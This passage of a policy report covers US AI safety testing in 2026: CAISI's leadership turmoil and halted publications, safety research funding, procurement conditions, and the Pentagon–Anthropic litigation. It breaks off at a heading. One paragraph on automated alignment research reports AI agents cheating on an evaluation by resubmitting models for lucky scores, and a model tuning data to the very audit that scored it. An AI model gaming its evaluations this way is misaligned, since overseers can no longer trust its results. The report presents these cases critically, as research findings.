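The two institutes' output is harder to compare. Even if CAISI's whole budget is charged to the 40-odd evaluations it had completed by May 2026, each cost very roughly half a million dollars. That looks productive, but an evaluation can be anything from a few days of automated tests to months of work with a developer's engineers. The two institutes' findings on OpenAI's products are not directly comparable either, because the teams examined different safeguards. The British work lasted months, and a small staff can take on few projects of that length.

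### What happened to CAISI in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, became CAISI's director, and officials forced him out four days later. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites a Washington Post report that the White House was worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the job. Giving up equity is a normal remedy for a conflict of interest, so other researchers may doubt that doing the same would protect them.

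His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Raman, who heads NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

In June, press reports said that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking that CAISI continue to publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). CAISI did not stop publishing immediately or completely. Its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is dated July, and it joined other agencies in publishing safety practices in October. But by August members of Congress were asking why the test reports had stopped, and in November ABC News reported that CAISI was no longer publishing its research.

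The administration also withheld the cyber testing framework under Executive Order 14409. A White House official announced on 3 August that it was final, but did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or disclose who took part. The public learned that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it.

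CAISI's reporting line changed too. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report by The Information that around April the Commerce Secretary invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage CAISI. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

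These moves could strengthen CAISI. A White House official told The Information that the administration was bringing CAISI's leadership closer to its AI policymakers because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Warnings may get a faster response if they go to someone who can act on them. Closeness to the President could also bring more money, and Kratsios has already told Congress that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources".

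Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Political influence could also work against a company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, and the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting it in June. If CAISI now published a damaging report on an Anthropic model, readers could reasonably wonder whether the government's dispute with the company had influenced the report, even if the testing was sound.

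None of these news reports describes the White House changing a finding. But without public reports, outsiders can no longer check CAISI's work, which makes the worry harder to dismiss. If CAISI received a larger appropriation and began publishing regularly again, that would be good evidence for the more favourable view.

### What publication adds, and the case for secrecy

If test results go only to the developer and the government, they can't help a hospital choose between two AI systems, an insurer price cyber coverage, or a rival developer check whether its own model has the same flaws. Publishing the results also gives the developer a commercial reason to fix problems, since customers may see how its model did.

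Budd makes a similar case for researchers and businesses in his letter. He points to CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek, which helped American companies avoid models with serious security weaknesses. In its budget submission, NIST measures CAISI's success by the number of published reports on frontier models. The target for 2027 is eight, or four if Congress refuses the increase. If the halt continues, CAISI would miss even the lower target.

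There is a serious security case against publishing detailed test reports. An attacker could learn from them which model is worth stealing, what it can do and how to get past its safeguards. Budd accepts that foreign theft and sabotage are real risks and that the NSA has an important role. Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA director decide when to share cyber assessments with developers and researchers. Publication could also reduce participation, because a developer that expects bad publicity can decline the next test.

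Most of these risks depend on what CAISI publishes and when. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it published scores on tests whose questions it kept private. For a US model, it could publish the name, the dates of access, the areas it tested and a broad result, but withhold working attacks until the developer had fixed the flaws they exploit. Agreeing these terms before testing would give developers less reason to withdraw. A result that revealed a new route to a biological weapon might have to stay secret for much longer, but hiding which companies took part doesn't seem to improve security.

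NIST has started another testing programme outside the classified process. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 27 July that the agency's AI Technology Evaluation would use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. Unseen data would make the grades harder to game. But a performance grade does not establish whether a model is dangerous or whether its safeguards work, so the platform would complement but could not replace CAISI's security testing.

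### Three proposals for reform

**Federal testing would need a larger budget.** IFP argues for $84 million a year, starting from how unprepared the government was for Anthropic's Mythos model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency still had no access to the model weeks after its release. IFP's main costs are $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards, $13.7 million to run evaluations and monitor the field, $10.2 million to share findings and work with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million to bring in technical experts. The rest covers support staff, computing, contracts and overheads.

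The total is close to the British budget, but this is weak confirmation, because IFP used the British institute's staffing as one of its benchmarks. IFP's allowance for computing also looks low, at 8 percent of staff and overhead costs, or less than $6 million. IFP points out that testers must experiment with different tools and set-ups to find the most a model can do, and long tasks for AI agents make such experiments expensive. Developers could supply the computing power for tests of their own models, but this would make the tester more dependent on them.

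IFP suggests that NIST could move money from its other laboratories if Congress doesn't act. The President's budget request would already cut those laboratories' funding, including about a third of the quantum and biotechnology budgets. Another suggestion is a non-profit foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work. It could pay for fellowships, but donations from AI developers would leave CAISI partly reliant on the companies it tests. A direct appropriation takes longer to obtain but avoids that problem.

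**Outside assessors.** Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists addresses independence more directly than extra money, which would not have kept Burns in his job or a report in public view. She wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the standards used in the classified cyber process. Outside institutions run these centres for the government. MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory, for example, and Carnegie Mellon runs the Software Engineering Institute. The centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use.

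The plan would add the outside technical check on the NSA director that Liu finds missing. It would do less to protect testing from political pressure, because the centres depend on government contracts and already work with the agencies whose judgements they would review. Liu acknowledges that another assessor would take time and money. Because access to a model would last at most 30 days, the centres would do better to check the benchmarks in advance and review only disputed results during the test.

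Federal testing would need **a statutory basis**. CAISI has no permanent legal standing, so a future administration could close it or change its purpose without asking Congress. The House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363 in June. A draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a process for voluntary agreements with developers and for classified and unclassified evaluations of risks to national or economic security. Because the agreements would be voluntary, testing would remain non-regulatory.

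The bill's $20 million is less than the President requested, and Congress would normally still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI would need.

Legal status alone would not have prevented the events of 2026. Congress could give the director a fixed term, but courts may not uphold limits on the President's power to dismiss officials. Congress would probably achieve more by requiring publication of at least a summary of each evaluation by a set deadline, with a narrow exception for security. Officials would then need a legal justification for withholding a result. H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act will both lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

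## How much risk can publicly funded safety research reduce?

Government testing can show that a model is dangerous, but safety researchers still have to find ways to make it safer. They train models not to deceive people, study what happens inside models, and build tests for dangers that nobody can yet measure. The federal government can pay for such work through grants, contracts and its own laboratories. The money reduces risk only if it pays for research that would not have happened anyway and developers then use the results.

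### Why developers may do too little

A published safety method is close to what economists call a public good. One developer can use it without leaving less for the others, and it is hard to keep any of them from using it. Suppose a method costs $10 million to develop and would save each of five developers $4 million. Together they would gain $20 million, but none would gain enough to pay for it alone. They could split the cost, but each would do better if the other four paid.

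The real shortfall is probably larger, because much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the industry. Competition adds to the shortfall. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, told Gilson (2026) that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma in which each expects the others to race ahead whatever it does, so each keeps racing. Jones suggests a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to pay for safety research. A tax is a legal duty, so a purely non-regulatory programme would have to draw on general revenue.

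Developers do fund safety research, however, and they share some of it freely. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that finds failures such as flattery and political bias in other models and trains them away. The work came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and the code is public. Developers can gain from funding and sharing such research because customers prefer reliable products and many researchers want to publish.

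Federal funding for safety research may displace private funding. If $100 million in federal grants led developers to cut their own safety research by $40 million, only $60 million of the spending would be new. These figures are hypothetical, but some displacement is likely because experienced safety researchers are scarce. A grant can move a researcher from a company to a university without increasing the total amount of research.

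Safety research can also advance AI capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. The technique made models better behaved but also much more useful, which helped start a commercial race.

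Both objections are strongest for research with an obvious commercial use. Developers have less reason to pay for independent checks of their claims or tests that might delay a product. Public funding for these checks and tests would displace less private money, and the results would be less likely to help anyone build a more powerful model.

### What the federal government funds now

None of the main federal AI budgets separates safety research from the rest.

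| Programme | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI work | $56.0 million for 2026; $73.0 million requested for 2027 | Measurement, standards and testing, including CAISI |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) AI research | $655.2 million requested for 2027 | Research and education across many fields |
| National AI Research Resource pilot, within NSF | $30 million for 2026 | Computing power and data for researchers |
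| Energy Department AI funds linked to the Genesis Mission | $150 million and $115 million, from a 2025 law | Scientific data for AI; national security uses of AI |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | No separate safety total | Military research, including more reliable AI |
| Grant review under Executive Order 14409 | No amount | AI vulnerability detection |

The pilot's figure comes from Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, and the NIST, NSF and Energy Department figures come from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a budget hearing.

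NIST's work is the most closely related to safety. Nearly all of the requested increase is for CAISI, with about $11 million for evaluating AI systems and $5 million for research and published evaluations of frontier models. The extra money would therefore go more toward finding problems than fixing them.

NSF's budget is much larger, but most of it probably goes to work other than safety research. NSF's *Super Intelligence* puts the agency's AI investment at over $700 million a year without saying how much concerns safety. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence*, a budget document, divides the money by directorate and warns that the funding may overlap with other programmes. NSF reports that one recent award of $100 million went to institutes working on mental health, new materials, science education, drug development and human-AI collaboration. Some of that research may make AI safer, but one would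 have to read the individual grants to find out.

The President's 2027 request would cut NSF's total budget by 55 percent. Under that budget, NSF expects to fund 7 percent of competitive proposals, down from 18 percent, so many good safety proposals would probably go unfunded. But the request is a poor forecast of what Congress will do. The President also proposed deep cuts to the science agencies for 2026, and Congress still gave NSF $8.75 billion.

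The Genesis Mission should not count as safety funding. The White House site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as a programme across 15 federal agencies to use AI for science. Its goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Congress provided $150 million and $115 million in July 2025, four months before the mission began. The $115 million, for the nuclear weapons agency, may support some security work, but its stated purpose is to speed up national security missions.

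DARPA has long funded research on making AI reliable and resistant to attack. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that DARPA work with CAISI and NSF to lead a programme on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), control and robustness. The plan did not specify a budget.

Section 2(e) of Executive Order 14409 has an even narrower purpose. It gave the director of OMB 30 days to determine whether existing grant programmes had money for applicants developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection", according to the Federal Register. In context, this phrase probably refers to AI tools that find faults in software. Such tools would help people defend against a dangerous model but would not make the model itself safer. The order provides no new money, so any grants would use funds that other applicants could have received.

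The UK has a programme with a clearer purpose, the Alignment Project, which its AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million (about $20 million) for research on making advanced AI systems act as their developers intend. Its backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropic funders, so the project may have attracted private money rather than displaced it, although some of them might have funded similar work anyway. NIST's AI budget is nearly three times as large but covers much other work, so it is impossible to tell from these totals which government spends more on alignment research.

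### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, concludes that the right amount is far larger than any of these budgets. His paper models a person who can either consume income now or spend part of it to reduce a one-time risk of human extinction. The risk after spending is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, x is spending per person, N is the number of people and α measures how well the spending works. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. At the best level of spending, the share of income *s* that goes to reducing risk satisfies

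s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

The term η is the percentage fall in risk from a 1 percent rise in spending, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent and arrives after ten years, and half of it can be removed. Jones values a life at $10 million, roughly as US agencies do, and gives no weight to future generations. The least certain assumption is that spending a full year of GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. Jones tests a wide range of values for that share rather than deriving it from data on safety research.

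The baseline result is that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change from the baseline | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
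| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1 percent of GDP. In 65 percent of the runs, it was best to spend at least 1 percent of GDP, which Gilson puts at more than $310 billion a year. In 33 percent, it was best to spend nothing, mostly when the risk was low and spending was ineffective.

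A simple check in dollars shows a problem with these results. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers a person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life, or a quarter of the cost. The model appears to compare the value of a whole remaining lifetime with one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten years. If it counted all ten years, the best level of spending would be zero in the baseline and about 5 percent of GDP with one future generation included.

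Safety research could still be a good investment. The baseline assumes that halving the removable risk takes a whole year's GDP, which is very pessimistic for a small field, where the first projects may be by far the most productive. A more sensible test is what a realistic budget would need to achieve. A programme of $100 million a year for ten years would cost $1 billion. At $10 million per life, it would break even if it prevented 100 expected deaths. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the United States, that means lowering the probability by about 3 in 10 million. Jones's baseline curve implies a reduction of only about 1 in 10 million, so the programme would break even if the first billion dollars worked three times as well as the curve suggests.

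That case is plausible for spending hundreds of millions but weak for hundreds of billions. The model also covers all spending that reduces the risk, including security and emergency preparation, so even a correct total would not be a budget for research alone. Shulman and Thornley argue more broadly in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending against catastrophes, without relying on the interests of distant generations. Their argument still depends on there being projects that reduce risk at a reasonable price.

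### How quickly researchers can find new methods

AI agents may lower that price. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model. The agents could see each other's results and code, but the rules barred them from copying a stronger model's answers.

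The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The evaluator combined several tests by their geometric mean, so a method had to improve results on every test to score above zero. For all ten failures, the agents' best method also beat the original model on another test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

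Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave them up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent, according to Anthropic. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

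The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the human researchers could not, and because the winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Most of the experiments used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's other abilities, but their check could miss a fall of about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The monitoring system also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a lucky score.

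An early test on a much stronger model is more relevant to frontier AI. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual safety training. The best result scored 65 percent on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 designed the data to raise the score on that same audit, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

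Researchers already had tests for all of these failures. An agent can try hundreds of methods against a known measure of deception, but it has no such measure if a danger is new or appears only after days of independent work. Even people may struggle to judge answers to some of the hardest alignment questions. If agents can cheaply fix what researchers already know how to measure, public money is probably best spent on building new tests and working on problems that have none.

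### The adoption gap

Finding a method faster does not mean that developers will use it. Suppose a research programme finds one that would cut catastrophic risk by 10 percent if every developer adopted it, and the developers that do adopt it carry 60 percent of the risk. If it works equally well for all of them, total risk falls by

10% × 60% = 6%.

If adoption takes five years, the benefit is worth less today. At the two discount rates in the 2003 Circular A-4, its present value is

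6% / 1.07⁵ ≈ 4.3% at 7 percent, and 6% / 1.03⁵ ≈ 5.2% at 3 percent.

Discounting alone can understate how much delay reduces the benefit of research. If the risk is spread evenly over the next ten years, a method that arrives after five years can reduce only the second half of it. The 6 percent reduction would then remove 3 percent of the ten-year total, even before discounting.

Adoption matters as much as the quality of the research. If a method cuts the risk it covers by 10 percent, raising the share of risk covered from 60 to 90 percent would have the same effect as improving the method to cut risk by 15 percent. As with voluntary testing, the share of risk covered matters, not the number of companies.

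The time from discovery to use varies widely. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, but reinforcement learning from human feedback took about five years to go from the 2017 paper to ChatGPT. A security flaw in a product already on sale is urgent and usually needs only a narrow fix, whereas a new training method needs testing on much larger models and may make the product worse at something customers care about. Lower instruction-following scores, like those in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, could make a developer hesitate to adopt a method.

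Public funders can shorten the delay by paying for trials on large models, free software and independent replication. They can also require the researchers they fund to publish their methods. But grant conditions apply only to recipients, so developers that take no public money don't have to use the published methods.

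## How far can federal purchasing change what developers do?

Conditions on federal purchases can reach developers that take no grants, because agencies buy and use their models. Before buying, an agency could require a developer to share test results, report incidents or provide a way to shut a system down. How much the developer will change depends on how much the sale is worth to it. An agency can also use its bargaining power to get a developer to remove safety restrictions, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic in 2026.

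### How a purchasing condition binds a company

If a company breaks a condition of a federal contract, the agency can demand a correction, withhold payment or end the contract. A company that lied about its compliance may owe damages under the False Claims Act, and serious misconduct can lead to a temporary ban on new federal contracts. Contract conditions bind only the companies that sign, whereas the FRONTIER Act's duties would apply to every developer above its thresholds, whether or not it sells to the government.

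Agencies often buy AI from a software company that has licensed the model from its developer. A "flow-down" clause requires the seller to put the government's terms into its own contracts with suppliers. The developer can still refuse those terms, but the seller must then find another model or give up the federal work.

Agencies can write purchasing conditions faster than most rules. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, but 5 U.S.C. 553(a)(2) exempts matters relating to contracts. A procurement statute, 41 U.S.C. 1707, restores some of the delay for new purchasing policies that would significantly affect people outside the agency or impose significant costs on contractors. The agency must publish such a policy, take comments for at least 30 days and normally wait 60 days before it takes effect. Officials can waive these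 steps in urgent circumstances. A term they negotiate into a single contract needs no public notice.

Procurement law also limits what the government can ask for. In 2021 President Biden required federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19, and several appeals courts blocked the requirement because it probably exceeded his powers over purchasing. An agency could defend a security test for the model it is buying more easily than a condition that covered every model the developer trains.

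### What the current instruments require

In April 2025 OMB issued one memorandum on how agencies use AI (M-25-21) and another on how they buy it (M-25-22). Under the first, agencies must test and monitor any system whose output would be the main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Under the second, agencies should stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, avoid dependence on one supplier, and prefer American products. A third memorandum, from December 2025, requires contracts for large language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. All three are instructions to agencies, so they affect developers only through agency contracts.

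The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that other agencies can buy from. On 6 March 2026, it released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for all its contracts for AI capabilities. GSA released it through its routine process for updating standing contracts, which left little time for comment, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). The clause would have overridden the seller's commercial terms, as Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains.

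GSA published a milder version of its proposed AI contract clause in the Federal Register in June. The clause covers data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The first draft would have given the government a licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose". The revision pulled back from that, protected trade secrets, and gave contractors written notice and a chance to correct a breach before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The changes suggest that public comment on purchasing terms is worth some delay. Contractors must still pass the terms on to developers that have no federal contract of their own, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping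 AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*.

NIST reports that, under a memorandum of understanding with GSA, CAISI will support evaluations at the purchasing stage for USAi, the GSA platform that gives agencies access to AI models. This agreement is the most promising instrument for reducing catastrophic risk, because CAISI already tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and a federal buyer could turn down a model that did badly. But NIST's summary mentions no pass mark, and the evaluation may come after the developer has released the model to everyone else.

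**National security purchases.** The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, covers the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other users of national security systems. The AI they adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and controllability includes the ability to monitor and correct a system. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

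| Instrument | Terms that could reduce catastrophic risk | Terms with other aims |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memoranda, 2025 | Testing and monitoring of high-impact uses, though mainly for everyday errors | Data protection, competition, American suppliers, ideological neutrality |
| GSA's proposed clause, June 2026 | Few, apart from some benefit from better data security | Data protection, intellectual property, ethical development |
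| GSA–CAISI agreement | Evaluation before agencies adopt a model | Suitability for government work |
| NSPM-11 | Controllability, testing methods, security practices | Uninterrupted supply, a choice of vendors, no ideological bias |

None of these instruments appears to require developers to test their most capable models for weapons risks before public release. NSPM-11 could even hinder an emergency shutdown, because a developer that learned its model was behaving dangerously on a military network could not switch it off without approval. The AI Kill Switch Act as introduced would require covered companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, so Congress would need to decide which rule applies to the government's copies.

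### What a federal sale is worth

Suppose a developer has $65 billion in yearly revenue, including $1 billion in federal sales, and makes a 50 percent margin on everything it sells. Its federal business earns $500 million a year. An agency then proposes a safety condition that would cost the developer one week of all its sales each year. The lost profit would be

($65 billion / 52) × 50% = $625 million.

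A developer that cared only about profit would refuse. The margin is the same on both sides, so it cancels out, and the developer accepts only if

federal share of revenue > share of the year's sales lost.

Federal purchases here make up 1.5 percent of the developer's annual sales, or 5.6 days' worth. The developer would need more than $5.3 billion in federal business to justify losing 30 days of sales.

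The true federal share may be much smaller. Developers publish little about their federal sales, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The maximum, averaged to $100 million a year, equals about 13 hours of total sales for a developer of the size in the example. A month later Anthropic and GSA agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1, which suggests that developers want federal customers for reasons besides immediate revenue.

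The example also overstates what many conditions would cost. A developer can keep selling its old models while it waits to release a new one. If a week's delay lost only a tenth of that week's sales, the cost would fall to $62.5 million and the developer would accept. Sharing test results or reporting incidents should usually cost even less. Purchasing conditions are therefore best suited to inexpensive safeguards and are unlikely to secure a long delay or the withdrawal of a profitable capability.

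A developer that loses federal approval can also lose private customers. Figma, a design software company, had built AI features for federal agencies on Anthropic's Claude. In May 2026 it warned investors that Anthropic's dispute with the government might harm its own federal sales, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reports. In the worked example, losing just 0.4 percent of non-federal sales would make refusal more expensive than the week's delay.

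Even when a developer accepts a condition in a federal contract, it may change only the version of its product that it sells to the government. Anthropic, for example, offers national security customers separate Claude Gov models with a different usage policy. A developer could add safeguards to such a version without changing its commercial models or the unreleased models it tests internally.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

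US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the undisputed facts before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

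On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the President require companies to accept and prioritise certain defence orders, to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. If he had used the Act, Anthropic would have been legally required to supply the government, and the purchase would have become a mandate.

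Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed within days. The Pentagon still kept negotiating, and on 4 March Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "we are very close here".

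The ban on dealing with Anthropic changed the bargaining because it threatened the company's sales to other customers. Losing a Pentagon contract costs a large developer little, but losing every customer that also works for the military could cost it an enormous amount. Anthropic presented evidence of potential cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It still did not give way, so profit alone does not fully predict how a developer will respond.

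### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for public criticism and had denied it a fair process before acting. She also found that the designation violated 10 U.S.C. 3252, which addresses the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. That statute did not let Hegseth exclude Anthropic from other agencies or make every defence contractor drop it. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI vendor.

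On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which also covers the risk that someone will "otherwise manipulate" a product. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority did not require malicious intent. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment, but the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates.

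The judges also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals court concluded that they had excluded a supplier for refusing an essential contract term, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. There is evidence for both views, and officials may have had both motives. The disagreement over terms was real and began months before the public dispute. But Michael, in his memorandum justifying the designation, complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and agencies later sought access to the company's new Mythos model.

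On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks one is likely because the court has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

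The second designation remains in force for now. Defence contractors may have to identify and report where they use Anthropic's products and remove them from covered work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Anthropic puts its losses in the billions of dollars. But it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It renewed its voluntary testing agreement with CAISI in May, while the Pentagon was excluding it, so its cooperation on testing does not seem to have depended on military sales.

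### The demand to suspend a model

In June 2026 the government went beyond purchasing and required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service mentions the demand but doesn't give its legal basis. De Mooy's account of a 19-day shutdown appears to describe the same episode, and she calls the measure an export control order. The Commerce Department usually issues such orders under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it restrict transfers of technology abroad or to foreign nationals in the United States. A developer that cannot reliably identify its foreign users might have to close a model to everyone to comply.

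If the measure was an export control order, it was a use of regulatory power even without a new AI statute, because Anthropic could not have ignored it without risking penalties. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that this reactive style of regulation has a "chilling effect" on research, because OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model if a similar order could cost it billions. Some hesitation could be useful if the model is dangerous, but a company can't easily prepare for an order when it doesn't know what will trigger one.

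### Persuasion and coercion

The Supreme Court's leading recent case on official pressure is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to cut ties with the group because of its gun-rights advocacy, and had offered one insurer leniency on unrelated violations. The Court unanimously held that this conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment.

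Under *Vullo*, officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they break the law if their conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's words and tone, power over the recipient, and any mention of consequences, as well as whether the recipient took the message as a threat.

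Hegseth's ultimatum had most of these features, including a deadline, named consequences and the power to carry them out. But *Vullo* protects speech, and much of what officials want from developers concerns conduct. An official who told a developer to submit its model for testing or lose a contract might apply intense pressure without targeting any opinion. The developer would probably have to show that the official wanted to punish something the developer had said. It could also argue that a model's trained refusals are speech, but the law on that is unsettled.

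In *Vullo*, a regulator pressured third parties, while the Pentagon was partly acting as a customer. Courts often balance a contractor's right to speak against the government's interests as a buyer. Judge Lin held that this balancing test did not apply to Anthropic's case, and that Anthropic would have won under it anyway.

A company may therefore have little practical choice even when officials stay within the limits set by *Vullo*. Anthropic broke no law by refusing the Pentagon's terms, so the contract demand was non-regulatory under the definition used here. But the designation that followed worked much like a penalty, and part of the burden fell on other companies.

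### When the buyer wants fewer safeguards

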